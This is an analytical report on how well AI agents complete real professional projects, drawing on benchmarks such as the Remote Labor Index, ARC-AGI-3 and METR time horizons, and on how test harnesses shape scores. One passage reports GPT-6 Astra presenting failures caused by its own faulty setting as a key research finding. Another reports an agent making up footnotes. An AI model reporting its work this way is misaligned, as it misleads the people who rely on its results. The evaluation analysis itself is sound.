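| Fault | Share of AI results |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

Many of these failures were crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Others made childlike drawings from basic shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. The agents could rarely check their work, particularly when that meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. They did much better at separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

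By July the mistakes had become harder to spot. One client had asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted with the picture was malformed and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have missed these faults.

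That problem also affects automated grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it still accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking progress. But it has trouble operating the same professional software as the agents it grades, so it misses faults that are visible only in that software. An acceptance rate from an AI grader is therefore probably too high unless people have checked a sample.

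#### Is 15.8% too low or too high?

The score exaggerates the gap between AI and professionals in one respect. AI's work is compared with finished work that a professional chose to sell as a sample, and the evaluators know which version is the professional's. That professional scores 100% by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce something worse. The index doesn't measure how often. If the second freelancer matched the original on 70% of projects, the fair comparison for Fable 5 would be 15.8% against 70%, which is still a very large gap.

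It may be lenient in another way, because evaluators in the original study spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging work that had typically taken a professional more than a day. A client who builds from the floor plan or edits the source files has more time to find problems.

The published 94.4% agreement between evaluators doesn't establish how reliable they are. Two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because both would reject nearly everything. This hardly mattered when failures were as obvious as an eight-second video. It matters more as AI work improves and the verdicts get closer, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall.

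Outsiders can't check most of these verdicts because the project sensibly keeps 230 of its 240 tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

#### Why the same model does so much better on GDPval

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare whole results with a professional's and count ties as successes, so partial credit doesn't explain the difference.

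The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain it either. On GDPval, models did worse as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of quick work that AI can't do, while models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

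The most likely explanation for the difference in results is the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as largely writing, web search and administrative tasks. Their own projects include much more design, audio, video and 3D modelling, which an agent has to see or hear to check. A firm should therefore expect results closer to GDPval's for market reports and closer to 6.3% for product animations.

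Like GDPval, the index is not a sample of all computer work. It leaves out tutoring and project management, which require contact with clients or colleagues, and back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily judge in a web browser. Including tutoring and project management would probably have lowered the AI's score, and including back-end programming would probably have raised it.

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects made up 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991) because they were cheaper than average.

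### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Employers can also test AI on complete projects of their own. Epoch AI's researchers know what their research, charts and articles should look like and can judge whether they would publish what the AI produces.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three complete tasks that Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave to AI in February 2026. Claude Code rebuilt the website for a complicated economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data, but after two rounds of feedback with around 40 comments, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied the body of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but made up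 the footnotes.

Ho found copying the article the dullest of the three tasks, yet AI did very badly at it, which suggests that how hard a task is for a person can be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Ho put the chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying, and expected the chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

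Epoch ran a larger test in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

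Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of the requirements for human employees that a model met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The paper calls 65% "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. The models may have met only the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work or save 65% of the time.

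In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A colleague who trusted that conclusion would have learned something false, and the rest of the research might have built on it. Yet the experiment could look mostly successful on a checklist, because the code ran and produced results.

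On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. Models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to decide what was worth measuring or showing.

Epoch also removed a task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is the clearest case in the study of AI taking over real work, but the 65% doesn't include it. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing at the remaining tasks even as the employer hands over more of the work. An estimate of how much of the job AI can do would need to include the dropped tasks.

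The test was also stricter than ordinary office work. Ho usually gets comments from colleagues on a draft, and a new employee whose first version met 65% of the requirements would probably get another chance. So the October result shows that Epoch can't yet leave these models unsupervised. To compare them with people, we would also need to know how many of the requirements a new employee would meet on the first attempt.

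The newest models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI at work, was more impressed by the same Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, which is very close to the claim examined here, and judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. In one demonstration, the model made a video from a single prompt, with no further feedback, that Mollick thought was about as good as a human expert's.

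The two results are compatible. Mollick had asked for something impressive and let the model choose the subject, so it could pick one it handled well and had few requirements to meet. Epoch's tasks came with a purpose, a house style and facts to get right. Mollick also found important gaps in many tasks, and thought these gaps had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

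### Desktop workflows

OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 desktop computer workflows that take a person about 1.6 hours each. Astra's 72.6% was a partial-credit score, so it should be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%, not with the 20.6% of workflows that Opus 4.8 fully completed.

Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI used an August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. The fairest comparisons are within OpenAI's own table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Astra led Sol by about seven points and took roughly half the time per task.

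Two crude assumptions give rough estimates of how many workflows Astra might have completed in full. The first is that the ratio of completion rate to partial score is the same for Astra as for Opus 4.8, 38%, which gives Astra a completion rate of 27%. But the ratio should rise as models improve, because a model that makes fewer mistakes completes more tasks without any. The second assumption is that each workflow has *n* separate requirements and a model meets each with probability *p*, so its partial score is *p* and its completion rate is *pⁿ*. Opus 4.8's two scores fit an *n* of about 2.6, and with *p* = 0.726 that gives Astra a completion rate of about 43%. The true figure could lie outside this range, especially as the tasks differ. Both estimates are higher than Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% and far below Astra's partial score of 72.6%.

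### A broader exam from Berkeley

Agents' Last Exam, a test run by a research centre at UC Berkeley, tries to cover a much wider range of work, apparently in more than 50 industries. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises both this test and GDPval for choosing their fields by share of GDP or from O\*NET, though that choice suits a claim about computer work in general.

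In OpenAI's table, Astra had the best score on this exam:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% |

In June, however, the website Tech Jack Solutions gave Fable 5's score on the same exam as 22%, a figure it traced to Anthropic's documentation. Both reports name the same model, so the test must have differed in some way, perhaps in the tasks, the harness or the scoring rule. A single model could plausibly score 22% under strict scoring and 48.7% with partial credit, but OpenAI's table doesn't specify the scoring rule for this exam.

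This greatly affects the apparent trend. A rise from 22% in June to 59.3% in September would mean the best score had nearly tripled, but within OpenAI's table, the gain from Fable 5 to Astra is 10.6 points. Until somebody publishes both models' scores under a stated rule, the smaller gain is safer to use.

### How fast the scores are rising

The Remote Labor Index is the only test here whose acceptance rates can be compared over time. Its highest rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. If that pace continued, the best AI would match the professional on nearly every project by spring 2027.

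Progress will probably be slower than that extrapolation suggests. The July runs had bigger budgets and added a critic agent, which was a one-time change. The first projects AI completed were also presumably the easiest for it, and some of the remaining projects need abilities that current models mostly lack, such as following music by ear or judging how a game feels to play. A percentage also can't keep doubling as it approaches 100.

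But slow progress from here seems unlikely. Models have improved considerably since July, and many of the July failures were close to acceptable. The ring, for example, needed better prongs. When many projects are one or two mistakes away from acceptance, a modest improvement in the models can make many of them acceptable at once. Hong and colleagues expect models to start producing acceptable work at Epoch one task at a time, as they did with the basic chart.

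Ho's forecasts from February imply that AI will probably be able to write an ordinary article or build a complicated website by early 2029, though Ho didn't expect to lose the job by then. Once AI can do one part of a job, the remaining parts take up more of the working day, and some of them may be surprisingly hard to automate.

### When work that needs correcting is worth having

Acceptance rates don't measure the value of a good draft. An architect who gets a floor plan with two wrong measurements can fix them in minutes, but the index would count the project as a failure. Someone who mainly wants to know whether AI is useful could reasonably object that the acceptance rate is too strict a measure.

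How much this matters depends on what an AI attempt costs. Suppose a client would otherwise pay a freelancer *H*. The AI succeeds with probability *a*, and a failed attempt still saves the freelancer a share *s* of the work, so the freelancer lowers the price by the same share. On average, the attempt saves the client *H* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*], minus the cost of running the AI and checking the result.

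For the median project on the Remote Labor Index, *H* is $200. Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects, so if its failed attempts are worthless, an attempt saves $32 on average. That is less than Fable 5's maximum budget of $150, though many runs may have cost much less. If a failed attempt instead saves 30% of the work, the average saving rises to $82, and most of it comes from projects that the index counts as failures.

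The 30% is invented, and the real figure varies a lot. A spreadsheet with a wrong exchange rate is easy to correct once somebody has found the mistake, but the malformed model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would probably have to be discarded. Ho gave two rounds of comments on Claude's article and then preferred to start again. The comments took time and saved none, so *s* was negative.

Mazeika and colleagues also measure savings with what they call autoflation. They take the cheapest method that produced acceptable work for each project, whether human or AI, and calculate how much the cost of the whole set has fallen. This leaves out the value of useful AI drafts, the cost of failed attempts, and the cost of finding out which ones failed, so it could overstate or understate what a client would save.

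Price affects the choice of model too. Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already aren't worth the cost of Fable 5.2, even if it would do them best. A cheaper model that makes a few more mistakes may be the better buy for internal notes, where a colleague will notice most errors and few of them do much harm.

An employer can estimate *s* directly by giving an agent a dozen recent projects, having staff bring each result up to standard, and comparing the time staff spend with how long the originals took. Staff time includes work on results they eventually throw away. If correcting the agent's work takes half as long as the original projects did, the agent is worth having, even if it couldn't have finished any of the projects alone.

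## How test settings change the score

A benchmark score describes a model under particular test conditions. Testers decide what the model remembers between steps, which tools it has, how much it thinks, when it has to stop, and how many attempts and what instructions it gets. On ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

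### The choices a tester makes

A model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. For example, the agent that was turning invoices into a spreadsheet might work out early on that two suppliers with similar names are different companies. Models usually do this in private reasoning, which is text they produce before the visible answer. If the harness discards that text after each step, the next request contains the earlier commands but not the conclusion, and the agent may merge the two suppliers. Long jobs can also produce more text than a model can take in at once. The harness can then drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or let the agent keep notes in files.

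Tools affect the score most when a task involves calculating, looking up or checking something. An agent that can run code will add up 3,000 invoice amounts correctly, while a model that has to do the sum in text will sometimes make a mistake. People should get equivalent tools so that the comparison is fair. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, turns off code execution and web search unless it states otherwise. It avoids search partly because a model's queries could expose the private tasks.

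Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers or acts. High settings can be expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model at maximum effort took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks. It produced nearly four times as much text as the median comparable model. A company that chooses a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the same results, and the tested setting isn't always for sale. The Next Web reported that one score OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level that isn't commercially available for Sol.

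A budget, unlike effort, cuts the model off at a fixed number of tokens, dollars, minutes or actions. If the limit is too low, the score partly reflects the limit. Astra set its limit too low in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI. A generous budget can make a model look better than it would perform at a firm that spends less.

The prompt can contain part of the solution. "Find out why sales fell" leaves the model to choose a method, whereas "compare returns by region, because the northern warehouse changed its policy in May" gives away most of the answer. ARC Prize's prompt for ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and doesn't explain how.

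### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, and one success is enough, its expected score rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) with four attempts and 97% with ten, even though the model is no more reliable. More attempts don't raise the score of a model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others.

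OpenAI reported that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in SRE-Bench "within four attempts", compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark tests the ability to work out what compiled software does. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra would succeed on about 70% of single attempts and Sol on about 25%. Some tasks are harder than others, so the single-attempt rates are probably higher, though they can't exceed 99.2% and 68.7%. A customer who runs the agent once needs the single-attempt rate, but the four-attempt score only narrows it to a range of almost 30 points for Astra and more than 40 for Sol.

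The practical value of several attempts depends on how easily the good one can be recognised. A programmer can run automatic tests on four versions of a program and keep the version that passes. But someone choosing between four market reports has to read them all, and may pick a persuasive one that contains a wrong figure.

Rerunning only the bad results also raises a score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They then used the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. They disclosed this rule, and much of the gain may have come from the stronger model. But the rule would raise the average even if the same model did the reruns. For example, a game that scores 50 or 90 with equal probability averages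 70 when run once, but 80 under this rule.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means ARC Prize tests commercial models on them but doesn't publish them. The remaining 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. In the game *tu93*, for example, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help, and they avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

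ARC Prize scores players by how few actions they need. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking and tool calls don't count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps each level's score at 115%, to limit the effect of one lucky shortcut, and gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

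The harness also stops an AI that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this hardly affects scores, since the AI would earn at most 4% for that level. But the cutoff also keeps an agent that learns slowly at first from playing the later levels, which carry more weight.

#### The people behind the baseline

For the human baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one try at each game and had never seen it before. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player's count, but it found that a single lucky run could distort it.

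People who got stuck don't affect the median, so the baseline is considerably higher than the average participant's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%. An AI that scored 60% would therefore fall short of the official human baseline but still beat the average tester.

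### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the semi-private games in July, even though it could already complete commercial video games. OpenAI's engineers reviewed Sol's attempts and found that it reasoned for a long time about each action and made little progress.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, which could include the moves that had shown what a button did.

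OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so the contribution of each setting is unknown.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had listed the ability to carry lessons from one level to the next among those the games test. A harness that deletes the lessons makes that ability hard to observe, so Sol's earlier failures don't clearly show that it lacked the ability. But Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester after the settings were changed, so poor memory settings explained only part of the gap.

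OpenAI ran this test on its own model a few days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record with 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with that score. But the two models used different settings and played different games. Sol's score came from the public set, and Opus 5's came from the semi-private set. ARC Prize's paper describes the private games as much harder, while its current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. The two scores therefore don't establish which model was better.

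### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran a better comparison when Astra came out in September, because it tested one model on the same semi-private games in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features for keeping private reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

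| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

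The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best result cost $18,817 instead of $26,098. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in OpenAI's, perhaps because it no longer had to work out each game again on every turn.

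More reasoning per move also usually made a run cheaper. In the provider's harness, costs fell steadily from $23,457 with no reasoning to $17,332 at maximum effort. A likely reason is that a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request. An office that reduces reasoning effort to save money could therefore pay more on long tasks.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but with private reasoning turned off, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it would reason privately and then lose the result.

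The small differences between the Provider Adapter scores are less meaningful because ARC Prize runs each test only once, and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six runs at different settings, and any of the top five could plausibly have come first by luck.

#### A misleading comparison

Astra scored 99.9% in its provider's harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard one. Many reports of Astra's launch compared these scores directly, which made OpenAI's improvement over two months look larger than it was. The Next Web made this comparison too, but later corrected it. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score. Changing Astra's harness accounted for 37 of the 92 points between the two reported scores.

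The published numbers don't measure how much Astra improved on Sol when both have good memory settings. The closest figure for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games. The gap between the models is probably also large with good memory settings.

#### What Astra's result means for the comparison with people

In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, so it learned from less experience than people did on these games. The baseline excludes everyone who got stuck, which makes the result stronger than beating the average participant would be.

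Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly ten times as much as paying people. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved, which comes to about $35 per solved game at the public games' success rate of 42%. Every run in the table also exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's current policy sets for a single semi-private test, so enforcing that limit would have cut all of them short. AI prices have been falling quickly, so this disadvantage may not last long.

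### Should every model use the same harness?

The main argument for a common harness is that it separates progress in models from progress in the software around them. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and later 30.2%, both in July, then to 62.7% in September and 81.2% by December. Memory settings were the same for every company, so differences in them can't explain the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the second July jump to better logical reasoning, so even this restrictive setup could detect real improvement.

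Testing every model with the same harness also keeps human knowledge out of the model's score. Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with access to three public games, then tested those harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The harness's designers had built in a strategy that suited some games and not others. As an extreme demonstration, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

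Later examples fall between those two. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gave Opus 5 a file system, a searchable log of past moves and the ability to run code. The model wrote 734 scripts and finished all 25 public games. Strands Agents presents this as evidence for its general-purpose toolkit, though its developers also wrote software specifically to run the games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.6% on a competition's public leaderboard with a much smaller open model, using a single graphics card and no internet access. That is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, but the games were different, and Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices. Results like these show what a skilled team can build for a known kind of task, which is valuable to an employer with thousands of similar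 tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar one.

One argument for testing with the provider's harness is that it matches what customers use. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and both settings are on in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a score without them doesn't reflect what most users of those programs get. Another argument is that turning these settings off makes the comparison with people unfair, because people remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize wants humans and AI to take the same test under the same conditions, and the provider's harness comes closer to that in this respect.

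Identical software may not treat every model equally, either. A model trained to write down its plans in visible notes loses little when a harness discards private reasoning, while a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses a lot. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard-harness scores for three newer models, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists their higher scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score | Difference in points |
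|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Faisal attributes the higher OpenAI and Google scores to provider adapters, and Fable 5.2's higher score presumably came from one too. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the other, so the ranking depends on the harness. The best and worst of these models are 31 points apart in the standard harness, but all are within three points of one another when they use their own memory features. The standard harness may therefore be measuring how well each model works without those features.

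François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed ARC-AGI-3, took a middle position after OpenAI's July test. He accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, but not harnesses designed for it. Comparisons might be less even when companies use different settings, but he considered that acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

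This seems right for judging AI against people. Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not published, using the Provider Adapter, which isn't a set of puzzle strategies. If the question is whether an available AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, that score is better evidence than the 62.7% score. The common harness is more useful for comparing models over time and for finding out what a model can do with little support.

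ARC Prize decided to report both results with labels, but the *Results* page puts GPT-6.2's 100% in the same unlabelled column as Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's 7.8%. Readers could make the same error there as the launch coverage did.

ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and it had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But it had earlier used the gap as evidence that AGI had not arrived, writing when it published the human results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That argument no longer works against Astra, but the games are too narrow to show that it is AGI. They are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and include no clients, conflicting instructions or requirements that change halfway through.

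### Coding and office tests

The effect on ARC-AGI-3 is unusually large. A game can last hundreds of moves, and the model has to learn everything about it along the way, so losing its memory lowers its score a lot. A short office task with clear instructions depends less on memory. Settings probably matter more as tasks get longer, so they would be especially important in tests of whole projects.

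According to The Next Web, OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. That variation is small next to the jumps on ARC-AGI-3, but it can change a ranking. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents in September, Fable 5.1 led with 70, while Astra running in Codex, Opus 5 and Fable 5 each scored 67. A three-point lead could come from that variation, so it doesn't show which system a firm should expect to write better software.

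A company may also change the model and the harness together. In the launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reported that web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark took 1.9 times as long with the existing Sol setup as with Astra in an updated Codex. This number is useful to a customer who gets both changes, but it doesn't measure how much faster the model is, because Sol might also have been faster in the updated Codex.

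### What a report has to state

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model and reasoning effort, and whether customers can buy that combination
- which tasks the model attempted, and whether they were public
- what the harness kept between steps, and what it did when the history got too long
- which tools the model could use, including web access
- the limits on tokens, money, time and actions, and how the tester scored unfinished tasks
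- the number of attempts at each task, the rule for choosing among them, and how much the score varied between runs
- the full prompt, and whether anyone had adapted the prompt or harness to these tasks
- the total cost
- the tools, instructions and number of attempts that people had, and whether the human baseline includes those who failed

Astra's best result was 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817. It came from a single run on 55 semi-private games at high reasoning effort, with retained reasoning and compaction. The baseline was the median first-time player who completed each level.

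## How scores are converted into hours of human work

Employers can't tell from a benchmark percentage how large a task a model can complete, and percentages from different benchmarks have no common unit. METR, a research nonprofit, uses human working time as the unit, measuring each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

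The hours describe how difficult a task is, and the model may need much less time to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it used until mid-2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result automatically.

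Next, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that each task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task's human time is four hours (√(2 × 8)) instead of five. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value.

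METR then runs the model six times on each task, in a harness that gives it tools, and stops it at a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model may have cheated. The result is a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer:

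ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*. The left side is the log odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50%. A more capable model has a higher *α*. The slope *β* is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles.

At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*, and the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). For any other success rate *q*, the horizon is

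*h*(*q*) = *h*(50%) × 2^(−ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))/*β*)

#### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, a figure from METR that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on. The first is 5.5 times the second, or about 2.45 doublings. For *q* = 80%, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) is 1.39, so *β* is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57. The rest of the curve follows from that:

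| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 27 hours | 12% |

The first row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the table shows how fast the horizon shrinks as an employer demands more reliability. A 50% chance of success may be enough for someone who can test the result in a minute, but someone who will send the file to a client unread needs a far higher chance, and GPT-5's horizon at that level was only minutes long.

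The 50% is also an average over different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the basic logistic model, which treats attempts as independent, predicts about 60%. Retrying a failed task therefore succeeds less often than the 50% suggests. But an employer can learn from experience which kinds of task a model handles reliably.

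### 27 hours in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow tenfold in a year.

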